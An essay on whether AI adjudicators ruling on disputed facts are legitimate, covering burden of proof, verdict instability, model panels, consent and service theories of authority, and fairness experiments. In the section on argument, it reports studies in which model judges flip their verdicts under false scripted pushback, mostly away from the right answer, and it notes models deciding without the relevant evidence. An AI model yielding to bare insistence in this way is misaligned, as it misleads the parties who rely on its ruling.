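# Legitimacy and due process when AI systems rule on disputed facts

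## What it means for an AI system to rule on a disputed fact

An AI adjudicator is a system in which a language model decides a dispute between parties, or drafts the decision for a person to issue. A language model is an AI system trained on text that produces answers to written instructions and evidence. Organisations now use AI adjudicators on factual disputes in journalism, in arbitration and on social media. Anyone subject to a ruling will want to know whether it is right. They may also ask whether it is legitimate, meaning that they have good reason to accept it even if they think it is wrong.

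Objection, a company that opened in April 2026, charges at least $2,000 to contest a claim a reporter has published, gathers evidence and puts it to what it calls an AI tribunal (SAN, *This startup wants AI to police the media*, 2026). In arbitration, the parties agree to have a private decision-maker, rather than a court, decide their case. The American Arbitration Association, which administers such cases in the United States, has an AI Arbitrator that drafts the award from the documents, and a human arbitrator revises and issues it (American Arbitration Association, *The AAA® AI Arbitrator*, 2026). On the social network X, users can tag the chatbot Grok under a post and ask whether the post is true, while a separate system, Community Notes, relies on users to write and rate corrections. In *Asking Grok*, Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs (2026) classed 17.8% of 169,137 requests to Grok from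 spring 2025 as requests to verify a claim.

The rulings differ a great deal in force. A reply from Grok is an advisory label that nobody has to act on. Objection's verdict binds the parties if they all agreed to that beforehand. If the reporter doesn't take part, the company still publishes a verdict, which isn't binding but can damage a reputation. A draft award has no effect until the arbitrator signs it. After that, in binding arbitration, the parties have only limited rights to go to court.

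### The parts of an adjudication

In an invented dispute, a local newspaper reports that the owner of a care home had two warnings about a faulty lift before an accident. The reporter has an inspector's letter as evidence of the first warning. Her source for the second is an employee the paper does not name, who says that a lift engineer told the manager about the fault three weeks before the accident. The owner accepts that the first warning happened and denies the second.

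This case has what an adjudication needs. Two sides disagree about whether the engineer gave the second warning. The record of evidence consists of the letter, the employee's account and whatever the owner produces in reply. The decider belongs to neither side, and the ruling has consequences, such as a printed correction or a payment.

In *The Forms and Limits of Adjudication*, the legal philosopher Lon Fuller (1978) argued that courts and arbitrators are distinctive because the institution assures each side a chance to present proofs and reasoned arguments. The need for an impartial judge follows from this assurance. A judge at a livestock fair is also impartial and gives decisions, but he has no duty to hear from the animals' owners. The ruling must also be able to withstand argument, because the parties can take part only by arguing, and their participation would otherwise be meaningless.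 Fuller also required a principle by which to judge the act complained of. In the care-home case, that might be a rule that newspapers must correct false statements of fact. Without some such rule, a finding about the engineer would have no consequences for the newspaper.

Grok hardly adjudicates by Fuller's test. Bobek and colleagues found that 79.8% of requests came as replies in existing threads, so there is often a person whose claim is in question, but that person isn't guaranteed a chance to respond before Grok answers. Grok is therefore closer to giving information. Readers may still treat its answer as a ruling, which is a reason to examine it alongside systems that let both sides present their case.

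A mediator helps the parties reach their own settlement and does not decide the case, according to the University at Buffalo School of Law. A US government guide, *Comparing ADR Processes*, arranges methods of alternative dispute resolution (methods other than a court trial) by how much control the parties give up. In mediation, the parties decide the facts, law and outcome. In non-binding arbitration, the arbitrator makes findings on facts and law, but the parties still have the final say on the outcome. In binding arbitration, the arbitrator decides the outcome too.

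Prediction can be confused with adjudication because the output can look identical. The American Arbitration Association offers a Resolution Simulator, which gives one party a simulated decision to help it plan or settle. Even if the simulator forecasts awards very accurately, its output is not a ruling, because the other party did not take part.

### Findings of fact

A finding of fact is a decision that something did or did not happen. *The Art and Science of Judicial Fact-Finding* (Rose, 2023), a lecture by a justice of the UK Supreme Court, gives everyday examples, such as how fast a driver was going at the moment of a collision or whether a signature on a will is genuine. Whether the engineer spoke to the manager about the lift is the same kind of question.

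Other questions in the case are not questions of fact. Whether the first warning obliged the owner to shut the lift is a question of law. If the paper had written that the owner "puts profit before residents", that would be an opinion. Evidence such as an engineer's diary could make it more or less fair but could not settle it. Other disagreements are about the meaning of words. Even if both sides agreed on everything that happened, including that the engineer remarked on his way out that the lift "could do with a look", they could still disagree about whether the remark was a warning.

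Models vary widely on that sort of question. *Same Rule, Different Verdicts* (2026) reports on six models that applied written rules to customer-support dialogues. In the 36 cases where the customer had stated the decisive circumstance only indirectly, the share of verdicts that followed the literal reading ranged from 43% to 92% across models. So a bare verdict of "false" on the second warning may be a finding about what the engineer did or a view about what "warned" means, and the parties would need to answer these differently.

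### Burden and standard of proof

The standard of proof is how strongly the evidence must support a claim before the decider finds it proved. *The Likelihood Ratio Wall* (2026) explains that in US law, a preponderance of the evidence means more likely than not, and clear and convincing evidence means substantially more likely than not. English civil courts call the first of these standards the balance of probabilities. In *Some Questions of Proof and Probability* (2023), Leggatt, a UK Supreme Court justice, explains why the civil standard is so low: a mistake either way does a comparable injustice, so the law spreads the risk of error evenly. Criminal courts demand proof beyond reasonable doubt because convicting an innocent person is much worse than acquitting a guilty one.

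A court may put a percentage on a future chance, such as the chance that a divorced person will remarry, and reduce an award to match, but it does not do this with past events. Lord Hoffmann said in *In re B (Children)* (2008) that the law uses only two values, 0 and 1, and does not allow a finding that something might have happened. On Leggatt's account, when a judge calls a past event probable, the probability measures how far the evidence justifies believing it happened.

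A system that splits a claim into sub-questions and answers them one at a time can find the claim proved when it is probably false. Suppose, for illustration, that the evidence makes it 60% likely that the engineer visited on the day in question, and 70% likely that, if he did, he raised the fault. A decider who treats each step as settled once it passes 50% will find that he gave the warning. But the probability that he both visited and raised the fault is 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.42, which is less likely than not. Leggatt discusses a family case in which the judge made the same point with invented percentages, and warns that such figures make a broad judgement look more precise than it is.

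The burden of proof determines which side loses if the evidence doesn't settle the dispute. Leggatt's main example is the *Popi M*, a ship that sank in calm weather. Her owners blamed a collision with a submarine, and the insurers blamed wear and tear. The trial judge found the owners' theory extremely improbable, but he accepted it because he had all but ruled out the insurers' theory. The House of Lords reversed him. He could instead have found that the owners had not proved their case.

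Thin evidence can have the same result even when it points one way. Leggatt asked his audience about a claimant hit by a blue bus, where the only evidence against the defendant was that it ran 80% of the blue buses in town. About two thirds of those who answered thought this was enough. Leggatt disagreed. He accepted that the figure makes the defendant's bus the more likely one, but thought too much information was missing, such as which routes used that street.

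In the care-home case, the evidence on the second warning may come down to one unnamed employee's account and a flat denial. On that evidence, whichever side has the burden of proof loses, whether the paper has to prove the warning or the owner has to disprove it. Whoever sets up an AI adjudicator therefore has to decide in advance which side has the burden, and tell both sides.

The system must also recognise when the burden of proof applies. *Challenges for Generative AI in Legal Reasoning* (2025) argues that a system undermines procedural justice if it decides on insufficient evidence when it should have called the fact unproven. In *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?*, Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026) gave models 300 real claims, each with its relevant evidence mixed with passages about other claims, and then removed the relevant evidence. The procedures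 they tested still reached a decision on 7% to 14% of the claims. Some of those decisions may have been right, because a model can remember things from its training, but neither party has had a chance to see or contest what a model remembers.

A second result from the same experiment draws less attention than the accuracy scores, but I think it is more awkward for operators. Given the relevant evidence, a small model answered "not enough information" on 93 claims, and a larger model from the same family did so on 151. When they did decide, they were right about equally often (75% and 81%). An operator who replaces one with the other in effect changes the standard of proof, perhaps without meaning to.

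### How a language model reaches a verdict

The operator is the organisation that runs an AI adjudicator. It chooses the model and writes the system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the parties usually do not see. The prompt would set out the burden and standard of proof, along with any guidance on evidence. A single instruction to give little weight to unnamed sources would come close to deciding the care-home case.

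The system then needs evidence, which the parties may supply or the system may search for. A search favours whatever is online, so it might find the inspector's letter on a public register but is unlikely to find the engineer's job sheet, which is probably in a van.

The model then generates its answer in small pieces of text, choosing each one according to probabilities that depend on everything before it. The operator's software extracts the verdict, which is a few words of that answer. A setting called temperature controls how much chance affects the choice of each piece. At a temperature of zero, the model should always choose the most probable piece, so the same case should get the same answer every time.

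An AI system may not reach the same verdict each time it judges the same material. In *Pinned and Still Unstable*, Ayyagari (2026) had four models compare pairs of chatbot answers ten times over at temperature zero. Depending on the model, between 0.13% and 9.7% of verdicts flipped, mostly on close calls. Ayyagari hypothesizes that this happens because rounding in the underlying arithmetic can vary with how a provider's computers group requests.

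Models from 2024 could give different answers to the same hard legal question. In *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions*, Blair-Stanek and Van Durme (2025) took 500 US appeals on which the judges had split and put each to three models 20 times. The most consistent model named different winners across runs on 10.6% of the questions, and the least consistent did so on 50.4%. A legal expert who read pairs of contradictory answers found nothing unsound in the analysis; the model had weighed the arguments differently. More recent models seem more consistent, at least on narrower tasks. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026), Claude Opus 4.8 judged 774 reports eight times each on identical input and reached the same verdict all eight times on 91.1% of them.

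Small changes to the input matter too. In *JudgeSense* (2026), which covers 25 model judges, rewording the same request made their answers less consistent on all four tasks. When Pavlíček and colleagues shuffled the order of the passages, all five readings by the small model agreed on only 200 of the 300 claims. Changing the model usually produces more disagreement than asking the same model again. *Same Rule, Different Verdicts* measured agreement on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. Repeat runs of the same model scored between 0.74 and 0.97, while models from different companies averaged between 0.55 and 0.78, with lower agreement when the rule was in Korean than in English.

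AI systems change their verdicts most when someone argues back. *Jagged Judges* (2026), a paper from Meta, tested nine models on items chosen to be uncertain. Asking again or making trivial changes altered 2% to 9% of verdicts, while scripted pushback, such as a false claim that three reviewers disagreed, altered 25% to 71%. When an item had a known right answer, the changes were mostly away from it. This complicates due process, the protections owed to a person before a decision against them, because those protections include a chance to be heard. Letting the affected person respond to a draft ruling may provide that chance, or it may let them change the verdict without giving a good reason.

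Human judges also disagree with one another. *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (2026) compares bail decisions in similar cases and finds that two different judges made the same decision only about 50% to 60% of the time. Some of that disagreement may have been proper, since the cases were not identical.

### What a model panel adds

One response to unstable verdicts is to ask the model several times and take the majority verdict. In the fact-checking experiment, the small model got 196 claims right by majority vote over five readings, compared with 186 from one reading. A model panel combines the votes of several different models, in the hope that the votes of some will offset the mistakes of others.

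That hope depends on the models making different mistakes. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured this with a standard formula for the number of independent votes a panel is worth:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\bar{\phi}}$$

Here $k$ is the number of models and $\bar{\phi}$ is the average correlation between their errors. Nine models count as nine votes if their errors are unrelated ($\bar{\phi} = 0$), but as only one if they always err together ($\bar{\phi} = 1$). Kohli's nine models, from seven families, had an average correlation of 0.391, so they counted as 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2 votes. Adding more models with the same average correlation could never raise the total above 2.6.

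The nine judges had to say whether one sentence follows from another. Their answers were scored against the majority view of 100 people, so some of the "errors" are debatable. Even so, their unanimous verdicts were wrong 9.1% of the time, whereas nine independent judges of the same quality would almost never all be wrong. Other panels also provided fewer independent votes than they had members. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) puts 32 models at about two votes, and *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) puts ten at about 3.5.

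A panel can reduce chance variation, but it does much less to correct mistakes that the models share. If all nine models tend to discount unnamed sources, the care-home owner wins by nine votes to none, but that unanimity gives the newspaper little reason to trust the ruling.

### How an accurate ruling can lack legitimacy

Suppose that the engineer never gave a second warning, and that an AI adjudicator correctly rules the paper's claim false. But the operator sent its notice to a dead email address, so the reporter never heard about the case and the model received only the owner's documents. The adjudicator gave no reasons, and nobody had the power to change the result. If the engineer had given the warning, the same documents would probably have produced the same ruling. The paper has little reason to accept the ruling, even though it is correct. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026),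 which is about government agencies, similarly argues that accuracy is necessary but not sufficient, and that people affected by an automated decision also need reasons, a way to take part, and review.

In a second version of the story, both sides submit evidence, someone independent questions the employee in confidence, and the adjudicator explains why it finds the second warning proved. A year later, the engineer's diary turns up and shows that he was abroad that week, so the ruling was wrong. Even so, when the ruling was made, the owner had a better reason to accept it than the paper had to accept the accurate ruling in the first version. Theories of legitimacy differ on where that reason comes from, and some put consent before procedure.

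Accuracy is still required. Leggatt observes that spinning a coin would share the risk of error equally between the parties, but that no court could decide a case that way because people expect findings to rest on evidence. Perceived legitimacy, the degree to which people regard a ruling as fair and worth accepting, is not enough either, because people can see a wrong ruling as legitimate. The newspaper's readers might well trust a one-word verdict from a machine more than three pages that admit the employee could be mistaken.

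## Where the authority to rule comes from

A newspaper that loses the care-home case may believe the ruling is wrong. If it prints corrections only when it agrees with the adjudicator, the adjudicator has no authority over it. Philosophers say that an authority gives people content-independent reasons, meaning that the newspaper should comply because of who ruled, whatever the ruling was. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Authority* (2004) separates this practical authority, which gives reasons to act, from theoretical authority, which gives reasons to believe. A doctor, for example, has theoretical authority about a diagnosis. An AI adjudicator may claim both kinds in the same ruling: theoretical authority when it finds that the engineer gave no second warning, and practical authority when it orders the newspaper to print a correction.

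Having authority is also different from being treated as if one had it. A state has de facto authority if people generally obey it because many of them think it has the right to rule. Whether it has that right is a normative question, and so is whether an AI adjudicator is legitimate. A survey can measure only perceived legitimacy. Many writers outside philosophy call this "legitimacy", so when they report that an AI judge is legitimate, they may have found only that people accept it.

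### Legal mandate

A court can rule without the defendant's agreement because the law gives it that power, but the law itself then needs a justification. According to functionalist theories, some ends, such as a stable social order, are urgent enough to justify a state's rule without everyone's consent. Settling disputes peacefully is plausibly one of those ends.

A legislature could give an AI adjudicator a mandate of this kind. Courts have so far accepted a weaker arrangement, in which an algorithm advises a judge who still holds the mandate. *Having Your Day in Robot Court* (Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia, 2022) notes that in *State v. Loomis* (2016), Wisconsin's Supreme Court held that a trial court could use an algorithmic risk assessment without violating due process.

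The American Arbitration Association's system works similarly, since its draft gets legal force from arbitration law and a human arbitrator's signature. No law appoints Objection or Grok to decide whether a reporter told the truth. Their operators might say that false reporting does enough harm to justify the role anyway. The philosopher A. John Simmons objects to arguments of this form. He argues that Amnesty International does valuable work but can't demand dues from people who never joined, because they may choose which good causes to support. Defenders of the state reply that a state, besides promoting justice, sets the rules of property and contract that determine what justice requires of people in its territory. A company that runs a tribunal can't make that claim, and a newspaper can meet its obligation to be accurate in other ways, such as running its own corrections desk.

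A mandate should also specify who is responsible for mistakes. Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025) argue in *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* that a society can assign specific responsibilities to an AI system without deciding whether it is conscious. They cite the precedent of maritime law, which lets a court seize a ship when its owner is out of reach. Making the AI itself answerable is hardly necessary for an adjudicator with a known operator, because the law can hold the operator responsible.

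### Consent

In arbitration, authority comes mainly from agreement. The argument from consent has four premises:

1. People can bind themselves in advance to accept someone else's decision, much as they can bind themselves with a promise.
2. Both parties agreed to accept this adjudicator's decision.
3. They knew what they were agreeing to and could have refused.
4. The ruling stays within what they agreed to.

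If all four premises are true, both parties have reason to accept the ruling even if they think it is wrong. They are easy to satisfy when two companies with lawyers choose an AI adjudicator by name for a dispute they already have.

It is harder to tell whether a clause in a standard contract gives an AI system the authority to rule. In a scenario that Chen and colleagues wrote for their experiments, John Smith buys a $2,500 camera online and finds what he thinks is a smudge on the lens. The seller refuses a refund, and the purchase terms require arbitration for all disputes. Both sides agree that a permanent smudge that discoloured his photos would entitle him to a refund, so they disagree only about the facts. In some versions, an algorithm decides the case, although the terms, as described, mention only arbitration.

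Simmons sets conditions for treating conduct as tacit consent. Among other things, everyone must understand the conduct as consent, it must be clear how and when to give it, and refusing must not do the person too much harm. Buying the camera is a clear enough act, but John may not have known that it included a choice of judge. How much he would lose by refusing depends on whether other shops sell the camera on other terms. A family that signs a similar clause because it needs a care-home bed this week has much less choice.

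Pressure does not always cancel an agreement, however. David Hume compared a citizen who stays in his country to a man who was carried onto a ship and can leave only by jumping into a stormy sea. Hume thought that staying aboard did not show that the man consented to the captain's authority. His critics answer that people buy health insurance, and soldiers surrender, to avoid something terrible, and these commitments still bind them. That answer does not address ignorance. John may have a duty to arbitrate but have agreed only to the sort of arbitrator he had reason to expect. Arbitration law has its own rules on this. Operators can avoid most of the moral problem by naming the AI system in the clause and asking for consent again once there is a dispute.

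Suppose a private tribunal emails the reporter in the care-home case, who has signed nothing, to say that it will rule in two weeks and will treat silence as acceptance. Her silence would not be consent, because the tribunal has no standing to set those terms for her. Silence can amount to consent when the person making the proposal has standing to make it. If the chair of a board proposes a date and asks for objections, members who say nothing have agreed to it. The legal scholar Lea Brilmayer changes the example so that a window washer swings in and makes the same proposal. The board's silence then doesn't commit it to anything, because he has no standing to propose dates.

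Anyone who publishes a story invites the public to judge it, as the operator could point out, and the operator is as free as anyone else to say the story is wrong. But the freedom to publish a verdict doesn't give the operator the power to oblige the reporter to accept it.

A more troubling reply is that a consent requirement protects the wrong people, since a paper that knows its story is false has the most reason to refuse. Critics of consent theories of the state similarly complain that people could escape a just government's authority for selfish reasons. In the newspaper's case, though, the owner can sue for defamation, and a court doesn't need the paper's consent. The delay and expense of going to court are a good reason to build a cheaper tribunal that papers would agree to use, but a weaker reason to let a company impose one on them.

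### Reliability

The legal philosopher Joseph Raz gave consent a much smaller role. On his "service conception", an authority is justified by what it does for the people under it. Kirby (2017), in *The Service Conception*, identifies three conditions:

- People act better on the reasons they already have if they follow the authority than if they don't. Raz called this the normal justification thesis.
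- The authority's decisions come from its own attempt to weigh those same reasons.
- The matter is not one on which deciding for oneself is more important than deciding well.

The newspaper already has a reason to correct false statements. Its editor wants the story to stand, so she may be a poor judge of whether it is false. If an AI adjudicator is a better judge, the paper will more reliably make the corrections it ought to make by following the adjudicator's rulings. A system that favoured whichever side filed more documents would fail the second condition, even when it happened to be right. The third condition might protect the editor's choice of which stories to pursue, even from a machine that would choose better.

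Authority of this kind varies with the dispute and the person. An adjudicator could have it over disputes about delivery dates, which documents usually settle, but not over the credibility of an unnamed employee. It could also have authority over an editor who has never met the employee but not over one who knows him well.

Raz later added that people must be able to know that an authority meets the conditions, since otherwise their belief in it is haphazard. Kirby argues that this requirement fits poorly with other parts of Raz's work, and Placani criticises the theory over the requirement in *Joseph Raz's Service Conception and the Limits of Knowability*. The requirement seems sensible to me for AI adjudicators. If an operator keeps a system's error rates secret, the parties can't tell whether they would do better by following the system's rulings. On Raz's amended view, the system would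 then have no authority over them, however accurate it was.

Raz and Simmons disagree most clearly about an excellent adjudicator that one party never accepted. Simmons would deny that it has authority over that party. Raz could accept that it does, because in his theory consent matters only in marginal cases.

### The argument from accuracy

Someone who defends an AI adjudicator by saying that it is more accurate than people, and that its rulings are therefore legitimate, is making a simplified version of Raz's argument:

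1. An adjudicator of facts exists to get the facts right.
2. This AI adjudicator gets them right more often than the people who would otherwise decide.
3. So the parties do better to follow its rulings than to follow those people or their own judgement.
4. If the parties do better to follow an adjudicator's rulings, its rulings are legitimate.

Premise 1 leaves out everything else people want from adjudication, such as a chance to be heard. Premise 2 needs to be measured, but test cases with known answers may be easier than the cases people dispute.

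An adjudicator can be more accurate than editors on average but less reliable in a particular case. Suppose the adjudicator is right 90% of the time and editors 75%. An editor who knows the employee and has found him reliable for years may still be better placed to judge this claim. A defender of the adjudicator can answer that she should submit what she knows as evidence, but that works only if the adjudicator can take evidence from a confidential source.

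A deeper objection is that accuracy supports theoretical authority, but the argument needs practical authority. An accurate weather forecast gives people reason to expect rain but puts them under no duty to the forecaster. The defender can reply that the duty already exists here, because the paper's own code requires it to correct false statements and an accurate ruling gives it reason to believe that this statement is false. I think this reply succeeds, but it treats the ruling only as evidence. If the paper later found the engineer's job sheet, it could set the ruling aside, and so could any losing party that thought it had better evidence.

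The defender needs a reason to treat rulings as final. Raz thought the ability to secure coordination was a major source of political legitimacy, perhaps the main one. Parties to a dispute also gain from having it end, and it ends only if each side will accept a result it dislikes. This is a real reason to follow a ruling one doubts. But it supports having a single adjudicator that both sides recognise, and a company's tribunal, a chatbot and a platform's notes could easily give three different verdicts on the same story.

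The philosopher Stephen Darwall argues that an authority isn't legitimate just because people would do better by following it. A client may do better by following her financial adviser's instructions, but the adviser can't demand that she follow them. Raz could reply that the adviser is only making recommendations, because people may choose not to pursue money. A newspaper isn't free in the same way to leave a false statement uncorrected, so Darwall's example is a weaker objection here than it first seems.

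Thomas Christiano's example is harder to answer. George, who opposes the Nazis, agrees to run one of their chemical weapons factories because he would be worse at it than anyone else they might appoint. He does more to slow production by following their orders than he could in any other way. The case therefore meets Raz's main condition, yet it seems perverse to say that the Nazis have authority over him. Nathan Adams would also require an authority to be trustworthy and to recognise the responsibility that comes with its power. An operator might meet those requirements, but an accuracy score can't establish that it does, because they concern its conduct.

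Simmons illustrates a related problem about jurisdiction by imagining a state that annexes part of its neighbour and then governs it well. Good government doesn't seem to make the annexation right. Functionalists answer that our intuition may come from real annexations, which usually bring injustice and violence. I still find the example persuasive, and a tribunal that begins ruling on reporters who never accepted its authority has the same problem.

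An adjudicator's accuracy still matters a great deal to the parties. A newspaper that ignores an accurate adjudicator without better evidence of its own treats its readers badly. But the adjudicator's power to bind the newspaper has to come from something other than accuracy, most obviously law or agreement.

### Fair procedure

Fuller's account of adjudication suggests that the authority to rule comes instead from each side's chance to present proofs and arguments. He wrote that "whatever destroys the meaning of that participation destroys the integrity of adjudication itself." Chen and colleagues conclude from this that automated adjudication is a contradiction in terms if machines can't respond to reasons. The Nation (2026) similarly objects that robot judges compute rather than deliberate, and so cannot give people the feeling that someone has listened to their argument.

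It is hard to settle whether a model understands an argument, but easier to test whether its rulings respond to arguments. An operator could run the care-home case with and without the owner's best argument, and then replace that argument with bare insistence that he is right. A good argument should be able to change the ruling, but insistence should not. Meta's experiments with scripted pushback suggest that current models may fail the insistence part of this test.

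The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron gives another reason for hearings: they respect people as having their own view of how a rule applies to them. On this account, the owner should get a hearing even if nothing he could say would change the outcome. A critic may insist that only a person can show this respect. A possible reply is that the respect comes from the people who designed the procedure to let the owner present his case, though this will seem weak to someone who has just lost a case decided by an AI system.

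Fair procedure alone doesn't give someone the authority to rule either. Brilmayer's window washer might hold a scrupulously fair hearing about when the board should next meet, and the board could still ignore him.

### What makes people see a ruling as fair

Psychologists have studied perceived legitimacy since the 1970s. John Thibaut and Laurens Walker argued that people value procedures that let them put information before the decision-maker because this gives them some influence over the result. Tom Tyler and others found that people can also value a chance to speak when it has little influence, because it acknowledges them as members of the community. But they must feel that someone has considered what they said, so a sham hearing does not have the same effect. In work on the US Supreme Court, Tyler and Kenneth Rasinski found that people's views of the court's procedures affected how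 far they accepted its authority. Giving reasons for a decision also helps, and losing parties tend to be the ones who ask for them.

Chen and colleagues tested whether these findings carry over to AI judges. In September 2020 they gave 1,710 US adults one of three stories about John Smith: the camera arbitration, a bail decision or a sentence for manslaughter. John always lost. They randomly varied whether a human or an algorithm decided, whether John had a hearing, and whether outsiders could follow how the decision was made. Every story described the decision-maker as highly competent. In March 2021 they repeated the experiment with 5,086 people, using only the bail story. Participants rated the fairness of the procedure from 1 to 7.

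| Change to the story | Effect on rating, 2020 | Effect on rating, 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithm decides instead of a human | −0.466 | −0.578 |
| John has a hearing | +0.297 | +0.287 |
| Outsiders can follow the decision | +0.305 | +0.295 |

In the larger study, a hearing helped the algorithm about as much as it helped the human judge. The gains from a hearing and from a decision people could follow add up to 0.582, almost exactly the gap in perceived fairness between the human judge and the algorithm. Participants rated an algorithm with both about as fair as a human judge with neither. When the judge and the algorithm did the same things, people still preferred the human.

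The experiment's result on explanations does not show that a language model's ruling would seem fairer if it came with a page of reasons. In the version that outsiders could follow, the decision came from a flowchart, and anyone could rerun it to see how a different fact would change the outcome. A language model can write a fluent page of reasons without offering anything like that flowchart, and the researchers said explicitly that they were not testing the effect of giving reasons.

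The setting mattered more than whether a human or an algorithm decided. When a human decided, the camera arbitration averaged about 3.6 and the bail decision about 4.6. That difference is more than twice the study's overall gap between humans and algorithms. Chen and colleagues suggest that people may distrust private arbitration, but the stories differed in other ways and the study was not designed to test that explanation. An operator that replaces its AI system with a human arbitrator might therefore gain less trust than it expects.

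Beliefs about accuracy accounted for an estimated 29.3% of the gap in the bail study, and beliefs about thoroughness for 27.3%. The feeling that John had a voice accounted for only 2.0%. These percentages depend on strong assumptions that the data can't confirm. If they are roughly right, publishing good evidence of accuracy could make AI rulings seem fairer.

Having a human approve the decision appears to be an even easier way to close the perceived fairness gap between human and AI judges. *Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap* (Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues, 2026) tested this in two experiments with 7,651 participants, adding a human who reviewed an algorithm's recommendation and had the final say. This removed the gap, even when the human barely scrutinised the recommendation, although it closed only partly among Black liberals, compared with fully among white and conservative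 participants. The paper warns of "human-washing", in which token oversight makes a flawed automated process look legitimate.

People also act on AI verdicts without much regard to their source. In *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information from Politically Congruent and Incongruent…* (He, Horne and Nevo, 2026), 705 US adults rated their trust in eight political headlines, half of them false, on a five-point scale. They then questioned a chatbot about each headline and rated their trust again. Each chatbot had a left-leaning or right-leaning persona and used only news sources that matched it. In the first experiment, 412 people used both chatbots. In the second, 293 people chose one, and 88.8% of liberals and 64.2% of conservatives picked the one on their own side.

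Correct verdicts raised trust in true headlines by 0.93 points in the first experiment and 1.09 in the second, and lowered trust in false ones by 0.78 and 0.85. Political distance between the participant and the chatbot made little difference. It reduced the effect only in the first experiment, and only for true headlines that were far from the participant's politics. But when a chatbot wrongly called a true headline false, trust fell by 0.96 and 1.02 points, about as much as correct verdicts raised it. Wrongly calling a false headline true raised trust less, by 0.45 and 0.27 points.

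The study by He and colleagues measured trust in headlines, not whether people thought a ruling was fair. Chen and colleagues asked onlookers about a fictional man's case, before most people had used a chatbot, and people who have lost their own case may feel differently. A larger problem is that, even with ideal data, high ratings can't show that an adjudicator deserves its authority, because people can be wrong about what is fair. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that an operator could stage long hearings that change nothing, or publish soothing explanations that are untrue. Low ratings don't prove that an adjudicator's authority is undeserved, but they are a warning sign that losing parties may not comply.

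### Questions to ask about any AI adjudicator

- Who authorised it? Ask which statute, contract or rule gives the ruling its force, and which organisation answers for mistakes. If there is no such rule, the ruling is a published opinion.
- Who agreed, and to what? Check whether each party knowingly accepted an AI adjudicator, what refusal would have cost them, and what the operator does when someone stays silent.
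- How reliable is it on this kind of dispute? Ask for error rates on similar cases, with the same figures for whoever would otherwise decide, and enough detail for an outsider to check them.
- Did both sides get a real hearing? Find out whether each side saw the other's evidence in time to answer it, and whether a good answer could have changed the ruling.

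## How courts and press councils handle a disputed fact

Someone who thinks a newspaper has got a fact wrong can sue for defamation, claiming that the published statement damaged their reputation. In many countries they can instead complain to a press council, a body outside the courts that rules on complaints against news publishers under a code of practice. The care-home owner could do either. A court would be slower, more expensive and more thorough than a press council, and it might reach a different result, partly because it would be answering different questions.

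### The right to be heard and the rule against judging one's own cause

The right to be heard entitles people to know the case against them and to answer it before the decision. In *Mathews v. Eldridge*, the US Supreme Court repeated its requirement that this chance come "at a meaningful time and in a meaningful manner" (Powell, 1976). An email to a dead address gives a reporter no chance to answer, and a two-day deadline while her source is on holiday gives her little more.

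In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), a case about welfare payments, the same court had listed what a full hearing must include. FindLaw (2024) reproduces the list:

- timely notice, with reasons
- a chance to confront hostile witnesses and to argue in person
- a lawyer, if the person wants to hire one
- an impartial decider
- a decision that rests only on the legal rules and the evidence at the hearing
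- a statement of the reasons and the evidence behind them.

Language models make the fifth item harder to satisfy than it looks, because they can remember things about a dispute from their training.

The rule against judging one's own cause excludes deciders who have an interest in the result, most plainly a financial one, or certain other connections to the case. In *R v Sussex Justices* (1924), an English court quashed a motorist's conviction for dangerous driving because the magistrates' clerk belonged to the law firm that was claiming damages from the motorist on behalf of the other party to the collision. The clerk had retired with the magistrates while they considered their verdict. They hadn't consulted him, but the court thought the appearance of bias was enough. English courts now ask whether a fair-minded and informed observer would see a real possibility of bias.

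Press councils apply the rule by having members leave the room when they have declared an interest in a complaint. IPSO is the UK's main press council, and its *Minutes of the Complaints Committee Meeting* (2026) record that two members did this at a December 2025 meeting. One left during a complaint against the Sun on Sunday and the other during one against the Daily Mail.

The operator of a language model may own shares or have former colleagues at a newspaper such as the Daily Mail, even though the model itself has neither. The company that developed the model also has an interest in stories about itself. The operator therefore needs a rule for disputes that involve itself, its customers or the model's developer, and the simplest is to have someone else decide them.

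### How much procedure a dispute deserves

A full hearing costs money, and *Mathews* is the best-known case on when one is worth the expense. George Eldridge had received disability benefits since 1968. In 1972 he filled in a questionnaire, and a state agency obtained reports from his doctor and a psychiatric consultant. The agency then wrote that it had provisionally decided he was no longer disabled, gave its reasons, and offered him time to send more evidence. Eldridge disputed one point about his condition and said the agency already had enough evidence. The agency confirmed its decision and the payments stopped. He could have had an oral hearing later, but he argued that the Constitution entitled him to one before his benefits ended.

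The court ruled against him by six votes to two, after weighing three factors:

1. The private interest that the decision affects.
2. The risk that the existing procedure will get the decision wrong, and how much a further safeguard would probably help.
3. The public interest, including the cost of the safeguard.

Eldridge would get his back payments if he won, so the private interest was in having an income during the wait of more than a year. Powell accepted that going without the payments for that long could cause real hardship, but thought it usually less serious than losing welfare, which goes to people on the edge of subsistence.

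On the risk of error, disability decisions depended mainly on medical reports, and doctors can explain themselves well in writing. Eldridge's representative could also see the whole file. Welfare decisions more often depend on whether someone is telling the truth, and *Goldberg* had called written submissions "a wholly unsatisfactory basis for decision" in such cases. For the public, hearings on demand would be expensive, and some of the money might come out of other claimants' benefits.

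On Powell's reasoning, an AI adjudicator that works only from documents is probably adequate for a dispute about whether a parcel arrived on Tuesday. It is much weaker when the case depends on an employee whom nobody has questioned.

The court's second and third factors can be compared using arithmetic, although the court did not do this itself. Suppose a safeguard cuts wrong findings from 10% to 6% of cases, and each wrong finding costs the loser $20,000. The safeguard prevents four wrong findings in every 100 cases, which saves $80,000, or $800 a case. It is worth having if it costs less than $800 a case.

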